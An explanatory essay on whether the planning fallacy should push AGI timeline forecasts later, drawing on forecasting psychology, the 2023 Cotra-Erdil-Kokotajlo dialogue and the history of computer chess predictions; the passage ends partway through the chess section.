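# Does the planning fallacy justify later AGI timelines?

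## The planning fallacy and AGI timelines explained

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than it does, even when similar past projects ran late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Building AGI looks like a large project, and large projects tend to run late, so some forecasters conclude that AGI will arrive later than the usual predictions. Others answer that adding time to correct for the fallacy makes sense when a forecast is based on a plan's steps, but not when it extends a measured trend, and that AI has often reached milestones earlier than experts predicted.

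### The experiments

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency that they published in a journal in 1979, gave the error its name. They had noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their work will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, they allowed, but the error also turns up where people pay a penalty for it. Their main suspect was the method of prediction. Someone who thinks through the particular job pictures it going to plan, and a building goes to plan only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, yet the chance of at least one may be large. If there are *n* independent mishaps, each with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>: 40% for ten mishaps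 at 5% each, 64% for twenty. Intuition does this sum badly. Adding a safety margin rarely rescues the forecast either, because the margin stays too close to the number that the planner first thought of. (Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law, makes much the same complaint.)

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the planning fallacy in people with a real stake in the outcome. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo and asked each for three forecasts of when they would submit their thesis: their most accurate estimate, one assuming everything went as well as possible, and one assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded the day each thesis arrived.

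| Forecast | Predicted days (average) | Actual days (average) | Students who finished by their date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Dividing actual by predicted duration gives a delay factor of about 1.6 for the students' best estimates. The true factor is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still had not submitted when record-keeping stopped two semesters later. More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date, though the gap between the average worst case and the average outcome was not statistically significant.

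Students who predicted longer completion times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their forecasts therefore ranked the theses well, but got the general level wrong. The worst-case dates were no more accurate than the best estimates, missing by 23.2 days on average compared with 22.6, because moving every date later makes some forecasts that were too early too late. Adding years to AGI forecasts could likewise remove their bias without bringing the typical forecast any closer to the truth.

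Remembering the past did not help much by itself. In a later experiment from the same paper, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled their earlier assignments were still a day too optimistic, compared with 1.3 days for students who got no such prompt. The bias disappeared only when students had to write a story in which the usual obstacles delayed them and they finished this assignment at their usual time. Students said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, yet predicting the same for this assignment would have been far too pessimistic.

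Buehler and colleagues then asked 123 observers to each predict when one of the students from the unprompted group would finish. Every observer knew the student's deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's past finishing times, and some saw both. The assignments took 6.8 days on average, which was longer than the students had predicted (5.5 days) and shorter than the observers had predicted (8.5 days). The typical size of the error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their forecasts, compared with only 2.4% of the students.

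This matters for AGI because the head of an AI company predicts the company's own work, while an academic answering a survey or a hobbyist on a forecasting site mostly predicts other people's. If the result carries over, company forecasts should move later, while outsiders' forecasts may need no change or may even need to move earlier. The result deserves limited weight, though, because coursework with a fixed deadline two weeks away is a poor model of AGI. Buehler and colleagues also did not expect observers' predictions always to be too late. Observers rely on the past record, so their predictions should be too early whenever the work takes longer than that record suggests.

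### The inside view, the outside view and reference classes

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) distinguishes two ways of predicting. A forecaster taking the inside view predicts from the details of the case, including its plan, obstacles and likely course of events. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and predicts from the record of similar cases.

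Their example was one of Kahneman's own projects, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reprints the passage. In 1976 he belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. About a year in, everyone wrote down how many more months a complete draft would need, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. This team was no better than the others and, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later, taking roughly three to five times as long as its members had estimated. The story is useful because the expert already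 knew the statistics but had not used them for his own first guess.

This is a good story but weak evidence for the outside view. In an extract from his later book in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman himself called the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke that should not count in its favor. He claimed only that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen. The LessWrong reference page *Inside/Outside View* notes that people have since stretched the phrase "outside view" well beyond comparison with similar cases. These experiments and anecdotes concern the narrow meaning.

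Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a paper on the costs of large public works, gives three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Take the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Adjust the forecast by placing the new project in that distribution.

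The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum. It describes the adjustment as an uplift, a percentage that the planner adds to the estimate and then changes if the project looks riskier or less risky than others in its class. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, so a planner with a $1 billion railway budget would start from about $1.45 billion.

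Kahneman and Tversky argued that how far a forecast should move toward the class average depends on how predictable such outcomes are. If *x* is the forecaster's own estimate, *m* is the class average and *r* is the correlation between estimates and outcomes in the class, the corrected estimate is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). Suppose the curriculum team had guessed 24 months, similar teams averaged 102, and such guesses correlated with outcomes at 0.2 (a number invented for illustration). The corrected estimate would be about 86 months, a little over seven years. As the correlation falls from 1 to 0, the corrected estimate moves from the team's own guess to the class average.

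The first step, choosing a reference class, is difficult for AGI because there are no earlier AGIs to look up. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a problem with little or no relevant record, where the expert has only the details of the case to go on. AGI seems to be a similar problem. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's partial solution is to compare percentage cost overruns instead of absolute costs. Development costs differ greatly between technologies, but percentage overruns may be comparable because they reflect how realistic planners are. The delay factor is a similar relative measure for time. It allows a comparison between a chess program and a driverless car, for example, though a forecaster still has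 to argue that either one resembles AGI.

Flyvbjerg also distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners competing for funds deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs. An AI company founder who is raising money may be prone to both. A correction based on past outcomes can address both without explaining why the estimates were wrong. However, it requires a record of estimates made under similar pressures, which students' predictions of when they will finish their theses don't provide.

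### Probabilities, dates and definitions

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, though people usually quote it as a single year. That year is most often the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a distribution is produced. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Both steps call for judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For "high-level machine intelligence", the combined curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. It was therefore fair to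 report either that AI researchers expected it around mid-century or that they saw a one-in-ten chance of it within about four years, since both describe the same forecast.

That forecast was for the date when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning the date when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The median for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than the first forecast, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close.

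Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what explains the gap between the answers to the two questions. The labor question came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would master, which may have made respondents think of hard cases. Only the question about machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The survey's wording rules out economic deployment as an explanation, although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, that full automation of labor also requires it.

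Sarma and colleagues themselves define AGI as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, which is much easier than doing every task. They note that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI similarly in its founding charter.

A planning-fallacy correction would change the forecast less than the choice of definition or the form of the question does. The 2047 median was 24 years after the survey. Multiplying that by the students' delay factor of 1.6 gives about 39 years, or around 2062, though this is only arithmetic, as nothing ties AGI to undergraduate theses. The shift of some 15 years is about a fifth of the gap between the two definitions. It is also slightly smaller than the effect of the question's form. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the median for machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities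 for fixed years put it 34 years away. A correction for lateness makes sense only once it is clear which forecast and definition it applies to.

### The argument in premises

The case for later dates comes to this:

1. AGI is a project, or the product of several projects.
2. Projects usually take longer than forecast.
3. The people who forecast AGI have not allowed for this.
4. So the forecast dates for AGI should move later.

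Each premise is open to dispute. Someone who dates AGI by extending a measured trend has not drawn up a plan, and their forecast may not have the same faults as one. People are well documented to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but in the one experiment above that tested outside observers, the work finished earlier than the observers predicted. A forecaster who has already added years for unforeseen trouble would count the same delay twice by adding them again, although Kahneman and Tversky would reply that such people seldom add enough. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that timelines should be later, not whether the correction should be months or decades.

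## The 2023 debate between Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2023, three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on AGI timelines argued about how large that correction should be. Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published the argument as a written dialogue, *AI Timelines*. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI; Oliver Habryka moderated. All three forecasters estimated the year when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The estimates concern ability, so slow adoption by employers doesn't affect them.

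| Forecaster | Median, in years from November 2023 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 | 2063 |

Each median is about three times the one above it, a pattern Erdil recalled in a later Epoch AI podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Erdil's 40 years is ten times Kokotajlo's 4. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and even Kahneman's curriculum team took at most about five times as long as its members had guessed, so something other than the planning fallacy has to account for most of the spread.

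### What each forecaster relied on

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same model, which Cotra drafted and Tom Davidson extended. It estimates the computing power needed to train a transformative AI, counts better algorithms as a reduction in that amount, and forecasts when someone will have enough. Davidson's version adds the speed-up from AI systems helping with AI research.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about the inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he expected training mostly on short tasks, with a little training on long ones, to be enough after a few years of tinkering. Cotra had moved toward him on both points, but she thought the systems of 2023 were poor at learning new things from a few examples and failed too easily on strange or hostile inputs. She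 was also disappointed by the products that appeared in 2023, which were about what she had pictured for 2021.

A modest disagreement about computing power became a large one about dates because of how AI companies were growing. In 2023 they could still train much bigger models just by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected training runs costing tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote workers would exist by then. After that, further growth would need new data centers, chip factories and factory equipment, all of which take longer. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the growth from spending alone would be enough. Forecasts therefore fall either within a few years or well after that, depending on whether the forecaster agrees with him, with less probability on the dates in between.

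Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. He wrote that he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of this. But if the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and used much longer timescales. Overall, he gave a 20% chance that AGI would take more than 175 years.

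Suppose Cotra's forecast gave an 85% chance of arrival within 40 years (the number is only for illustration). If doubt about the model leads a forecaster to give equal weight to a second forecast of 15% by the same date, the combined chance is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50%, so the median is 40 years. Erdil's late date therefore comes mainly from doubt about the model, and it is a misreading to cite it as an example of correcting for the planning fallacy.

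### Multiplying or adding

Cotra brought up Hofstadter's law. She gave Kokotajlo's median scenario about half the probability that he gave it. The scenario made sense to her, but so did others, and his timetable seemed to leave little room for things taking longer than expected. Erdil added that he could make the same complaint about Cotra. (Habryka's summary credits the complaint to Erdil alone.)

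Kokotajlo suggested that the real difference was in how they corrected their forecasts. The other two seemed to multiply the remaining time, while he would do something more like adding three years. The reply was that they did multiply, that this is the right way to lengthen any forecast, and that adding a fixed amount is a poor method without a strong reason specific to the field.

The choice between doubling a forecast and adding three years to it hardly matters for short forecasts, but it matters more the longer the forecast is. Four years becomes eight if doubled and seven if three years are added, while 13 years becomes 26 or 16, and 40 years becomes 80 or 43.

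The two rules also imply different changes in the predicted date as time passes. Suppose AGI will arrive in year *T*, and a forecaster always estimates the remaining time at half its true length. In year *t* they predict *t* + (*T* − *t*)/2, which moves half a year later each year. More generally, a constant delay factor *k* gives a slip rate of 1 − 1/*k*, where the slip rate is how far the predicted date moves per calendar year. A forecaster who is always three years short predicts *T* − 3, which stays fixed until that year arrives. So a long record of someone's forecasts can help show which kind of error they make, even before AGI arrives.

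Evidence from ordinary projects favors multiplying an estimate over adding a fixed number of years. Three extra years would be far too many for an undergraduate thesis and too few for the Israeli curriculum, which overran by about six. Flyvbjerg's uplifts for public works are percentages for the same reason. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this, but argued that most of an AGI forecast isn't a project plan.

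### Steps and trends

He wrote that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies to forecasts made mainly by imagining a series of steps, not to those made mainly by extending a trend. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nobody looks at a graph of that trend and halves its slope from today onward because projects tend to run late.

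There is good reason to think he is right. Planners go wrong by leaving out mishaps, but a measured trend already includes them. The slope of Moore's law reflects the failed chip designs and delayed factories of the past fifty years, so a forecaster who predicts slower progress to allow for mishaps counts them twice.

The arithmetic makes the same point. If a quantity stands at *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *D* days, it reaches a threshold *H*\* after

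*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*\*/*H*<sub>0</sub>) days.

Doubling this answer while keeping the threshold fixed means claiming that *D* will be twice as long from now on. That could happen, for instance if the money runs out, but the claim needs evidence about chips or budgets, which people's general tendency to be optimistic about their own plans doesn't provide.

Kokotajlo's principle protected his own forecast from the planning fallacy less than one might expect. He thought that scenarios with early AGI looked more like plans and that scenarios with late AGI looked more like trends, so he applied the multiplying rule to the early ones. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away. Because things take longer than he expects, he doubled the two years to four, which is roughly how he arrived at 2027. His median therefore started as an imagined sequence of steps, the kind of forecast that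 he agreed needs correcting. Cotra put some weight on the idea that he took AGI to be only a few years off because he could see how it would be done, and she thought this was a poor guide to the real world.

On the other hand, Kokotajlo had already corrected for the planning fallacy, and by more than the students' record would justify. Someone who hears "2027" in 2023 and doubles the remaining time to correct for it again gets 2031, which is eight years away, four times his original estimate of two. He said he could be persuaded to add a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

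Earlier in the conversation, he had also admitted to falling for "the planning fallacy & efficient market hypothesis fallacy". For three years he had assumed that at least one laboratory would enthusiastically pursue whichever route to AGI was fastest, but none had done so as eagerly as he expected. This stretches the term "planning fallacy" a little, since most of these laboratories' plans weren't his own. He now thought that tedious engineering and a lack of conviction might hold AI back over the next five years more than a shortage of computing power would. He thought the mistake changed his timeline by only a few years, because it didn't affect his estimate of the computing power needed.

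### The threshold brings judgment back

Anyone who forecasts AGI from a trend line has to choose what level counts as AGI, and that choice can move the date as much as any correction for the planning fallacy.

An exchange in the comments under the dialogue shows this well. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A commenter who was answering Erdil recalled that this horizon had doubled about every 200 days for several years and had reached 40 minutes. Using those two numbers (newer models have since far outrun the second), the formula above gives these waiting times:

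| Task length that counts as the goal | Doublings needed from 40 minutes | Years at 200 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 11.6 | 6.3 |

Every row uses the same trend, but the last answer is more than three times the first. The commenter estimated about four years until AI can do a day's research or coding as well as a professional, twice what the first row gives. He or she doesn't derive the number, but warns that succeeding at a long task half the time is different from doing it as well as a human. Allowing for that difference requires judgment, and may have doubled the forecast here.

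In the dialogue, Cotra thought that the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had forecast AI from the growth of computing power, was looking very good in hindsight. Erdil, who knew the forecast only at second hand, understood that in 1988 Moravec had predicted AI comparable to the human brain by about 2010. If Cotra's own median of about 2037 proved right, it would have taken 49 years instead of the predicted 22, a delay factor of 2.2. Erdil was checking Moravec's date, whereas Cotra was praising him for choosing the right variable. A forecaster can do that and still be decades out by misjudging how much computing power is enough.

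A forecaster who estimates what remains to be done after the measured quantity has reached its target is planning again, and can again miss steps. The debate included disagreements about this remaining work. One commenter argued that AI able to take over 99% of remote jobs would have to manage software projects that take a skilled engineer a week, and that language models lacked the long-term memory and exploratory way of working these projects require. Kokotajlo replied that both were already improving, and that he would admit to being wrong if four years passed without significant progress. Erdil had a similar worry about strange gaps in ability, such as GPT-4's reported weakness at tic-tac-toe.

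The distinction between steps and trends is therefore sound, but it applies to the parts of a forecast more often than to the whole. If the trend takes *a* years to reach the threshold and the leftover work is estimated to take *b* years, a delay factor *k* should multiply only the second part, which gives *a* + *kb*. With a delay factor of two, three years of trend and one year of leftover work come to five years, whereas doubling everything would give eight. Estimating *b* is harder, and forecasters who work from trends often leave it out.

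### Whether unknowns only delay

Cotra also argued for later dates on the grounds that when the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, doubt on almost any point pushes toward "more", since there is little room for it to push the other way. Asked why this wouldn't hold for twenty years too, she said it might, but there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over twenty years than over four.

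One commenter replied with nearly the opposite view, arguing that unknown unknowns differ from the planning fallacy and should widen a forecast in both directions, because there may be unknown accelerants as well as unknown obstacles. The commenter considered it a serious mistake to only ever add time for them.

General ignorance is a reason to expect a longer wait for AGI on average, but it doesn't by itself make the median later. For example, a forecast might have a median of four years, with a 16% chance of arrival within two years and a 16% chance of a wait longer than eight. These numbers describe a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical when one measures time in doublings. If the forecaster becomes twice as uncertain on that scale, both chances rise to 31% and the median stays at four years. The average wait, however, rises from about five years to more than ten, because a delay can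 last for decades while an acceleration can save four years at most.

Cotra's conclusion holds when the early date depends on several things all going right. If AGI within four years needs four independent conditions, each with an 85% chance, the chance of all four is 52%. Someone who then notices a fifth condition with the same odds has to lower this to 44%, which moves the median past four years. Kahneman and Tversky's point about mishaps uses the same arithmetic. Cotra's specific doubts concerned learning from few examples, robustness and the efficiency of companies, so they support a later date in this way if AGI needs all of those problems solved. Kokotajlo denied that it needs robustness solved first. He thought that a large population of AI agents could make progress by noticing and recovering from errors, without first learning to avoid them.

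The commenter on the other side of the thread had worked in civil engineering and in bringing consumer products to market, where unknowns mostly caused delays. In computer chips and solar panels, they seemed to balance out or even help. The reply was that engineering and product launches are just where the planning fallacy operates, and that the bias is about how people forecast, "not about the world". That seems only half right, because some surprises are more likely to delay a single project than a whole field, whatever method the forecaster uses. A bridge can't open until its last part is finished, so one bad surprise holds up the whole project. But many manufacturers make solar panels, and the best panel in a given year comes from whichever of them had good luck.

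### Choosing a reference class

Much of the disagreement is about what AGI resembles. Cotra mentioned driverless cars, whose vision systems had looked good enough years earlier except in rare or hostile conditions. Erdil, once he set the computing-power model aside, compared AGI to technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build. Kokotajlo compared it to Moore's law. Each comparison is reasonable and supports the median of the person who made it, so exchanging comparisons was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

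One way to choose the class is to ask what it is supposed to measure. Cotra's remark about society-wide changes concerns how long such changes take, which affects how plausible a four-year transformation is at the outset. A delay factor measures how wrong a certain kind of forecast tends to be, so the other cases have to resemble the forecast more than they resemble the technology. A chief executive's prediction about their company's next product belongs with other executives' predictions about their own products, and an extrapolated benchmark score belongs with other extrapolated scores, even when both predictions are about AI.

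A proposed reference class is easy to test if some of its predictions can already be checked. If forecasts of AI progress belong in the same class as forecasts of when railways and theses will be finished, then most of the smaller milestones that people predicted in 2023 should have arrived late.

### How the forecasts have done so far

In the median world Erdil had described, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in about five years. In ten years, a single laboratory might earn around $30 billion a year, and the AI industry would look like the technology industry of 2023, valuable without having transformed the economy.

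The first two came much sooner. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, after 20 months. The Business Times (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Annualized revenue extrapolates a recent period's sales to a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds revenue over the past twelve months, but the forecast was for 2033.

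About a year after the dialogue, Cotra reviewed her expectations in the comments on the page that Habryka and colleagues published. Around the time of the conversation, she had begun funding benchmarks made of tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and had expected AI agents to master them in two to three years. Agents now looked likely to master such benchmarks in one to one and a half years. Another commenter objected that on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, the models tested had failed nearly every task that took humans more than 40 minutes, though those times came from the fastest expert teams. Cotra had been too optimistic about products for the second time. She had expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it to arrive before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, but it hadn't appeared.

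During the dialogue, Kokotajlo quickly wrote a six-stage scenario to draw out the others' reactions. It ran from a model better than GPT-4 in early 2024, through a general-purpose agent in the third quarter of that year, to superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He later stressed that the scenario was a year or so faster than his median forecast. The third quarter of 2026 has now ended without superintelligence. When the participants returned to the scenario in 2026, one commenter suggested that its dates looked good if the time from November 2023 to each of them was multiplied by 1.7, and Kokotajlo agreed.

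| Milestone | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (Erdil) | 5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Laboratory revenue of $30 billion a year (Erdil) | 10 | under 3, annualized | below 0.3 |
| Agent benchmarks mastered (Cotra) | 2–3 | 1–1.5, as projected after a year | 0.5 |
| General-purpose agent (Kokotajlo's stage 2) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Stronger model and agent (Kokotajlo's stage 3) | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

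The waits for Kokotajlo's stages are measured to the middle of the quarter that the comment named, and the stages are vague enough that someone else might date them differently. Even so, the pattern fits his principle better than it fits a general rule of adding time. The scenario he imagined step by step ran late by about as much as the students' theses did, and by a little less than the doubling he had applied to get his median. Cotra's figure for benchmarks matched the history of MATH, an earlier test of competition mathematics problems that AI systems had mastered about two and a half years after its release. This was reference class forecasting on a small scale, and it gave dates that were too late. Erdil's picture of the future did too, and he wrote in 2026 that his predictions about the rate of progress had been consistently too pessimistic because he was hedging against the possibility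 that the current approach would hit a bottleneck. Five milestones from three people, all in the same unusually fast period, can't establish much, but they show that a correction for delay can overshoot.

None of this settles when remote jobs will be automatable. In his own review, Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30. He said that AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown two to three times as fast as he expected, while the abilities he considered decisive, such as staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently, were roughly on trend. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he later gave 30 to 35 years or more, but for a different milestone, growth of more than 5% a year in US economic output. Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter. She wrote that they would have matched Kokotajlo's, which was still 2027 at that point, if the assistants had arrived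 as well.

Kokotajlo's four years run out in November 2027, but missing that date would be only weak evidence against him. At the time of the dialogue, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favors Erdil over Kokotajlo by about 1.9 to 1, since Erdil gave that outcome 94% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%, whereas if it does arrive, the evidence favors Kokotajlo by more than 8 to 1.

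According to Kokotajlo, he and Erdil also found a narrower test of their disagreement over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of these experiments for him, in place of human engineers. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years.

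## Computer chess and Go

Most of the 2023 AGI forecasts can't be checked yet. But we can check the forecasts people made over decades about when a computer would beat the best human at chess, and later at Go, an older board game in which players surround territory with stones. The first chess forecasts were decades too early, while many later ones for both games were too late.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

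In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon presented the forecast in a talk, which the journal *Operations Research* published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Simon based the forecast on the speed of research and on existing programs, though he conceded that there were still very few of them. One played fairly good checkers, and several others played chess at a rudimentary level.

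In May 1997, IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. The wait was 40 years instead of 10, a delay factor of 4. (Kasparov kept his title, so on a strict reading the prediction still hasn't come true.)

Simon and Newell also expected progress to come from programs that solved problems with rules of thumb, as people do, whereas Deep Blue relied on examining enormous numbers of positions. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Horgan, 1996), an interview with Deep Blue's developers, the programmer Joseph Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had failed miserably. His colleague Murray Campbell said that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that playing near the champion's level would require examining 100 million positions per second. If Campbell is right, Simon and Newell left out the largest requirement,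 and estimating the ones they knew about more carefully would not have corrected their date.

Simon acknowledged that his forecast was off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. But in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

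### Where Hofstadter's law comes from

Chess forecasts were the original example of Hofstadter's law. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that people in the early days of computer chess used to estimate that a computer champion was ten years away, but that ten years later, one still seemed more than ten years away. In the terms used earlier, the forecast had a slip rate of at least 1.

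A forecast of ten years would have had a delay factor of 4 in 1957, 3 in 1967 and 2 in 1977. In 1987 it would have been exactly right, without anyone having become better at forecasting. In that year, someone who had learned from Simon's mistake to multiply by four would have predicted 2027 instead of 1997.

Some people did overcorrect. David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In the early 1970s he had also speculated that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's blog post *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints these remarks. By 1990, Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue,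 was regularly beating International Masters.

Hofstadter made a different kind of mistake. In his book, he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after its first match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

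Hofstadter speculated that a computer chess champion would arrive only when AGI did, which made chess look much harder than it was. He misjudged what the task required, not how long the work would take, and adding time to his forecast would have made it less accurate.

### Forecasts from playing strength

Computer chess also had a good measure of progress. A player's rating goes up or down according to results against other rated players. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains the system, which takes its name from its inventor, Arpad Elo. A player with a rating *x* points above an opponent's should score, on average, this share of the available points:

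1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*x*/400</sup>).

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating is expected to score about 76%. A master has a rating of at least 2200, a grandmaster needs 2500, and Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives enough of the history to draw the trend. Hsu and his colleagues had built Deep Thought as graduate students, and three of the four had since moved to IBM to build its successor. For each program after the 1966 one, the table draws a straight line from the 1966 program through the later program and extends it to the champion's level. That level was about 2800 on the international scale and about 2900 on the American scale that Hsu and colleagues used, so each line gives two dates for reaching it.

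| Year | Program | Rating | Points per year since 1966 | Year the line reaches 2800 / 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 | – | – |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's program | 2000 | 38 | 2000 / 2002 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | 41 | 1998 / 2000 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 44 | 1996 / 1998 |

Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1979, the year Hofstadter published his law, would have predicted Deep Blue's 1997 win three to five years too late. Hofstadter's law predicts the opposite error, a forecast that is too early.

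These lines were drawn with hindsight, and the starting point matters. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) puts computer chess in 1956 at about 800, a beginner's level. Ratings then rose about 70 points a year to reach 1500 in 1966, and at that pace a program would have reached 2800 in about 1985. A forecast based on the first decade's trend would therefore have been about 12 years too early. The forecast would also have rested on poor data, since AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), could not find the source of Moravec's early ratings.

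Levy published a forecast of this kind before the event. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion among chess players on the early internet, describes how he extended the ratings from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. He made the forecast in 1986 and the event came in 1997, so the wait was 11 years instead of 8, a delay factor of 1.4.

How good that looks depends on what counts as success, even in chess. Winning one short match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player. Levy (1997) compared Deep Blue with the leading humans after the match and placed it among the top four players in the world, but didn't claim that it was better than Kasparov. AI Impacts found that a program's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006, nine years after the match, when Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. By that standard, Levy's line was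 12 years too early and its delay factor was 2.5.

### The builders' own date

Hsu and colleagues used a different trend, which linked playing strength to computing speed. Looking one move by one player further ahead added about 200 rating points and required examining about six times as many positions. A machine that is *s* times faster should therefore gain

200 × log<sub>6</sub>(*s*) points.

They planned to make the next machine at least 1,000 times faster. That would add about 770 rating points to Deep Thought's level of about 2600, bringing it to roughly 3400, far above any human. They expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992 and thought that, with other improvements, it might beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992".

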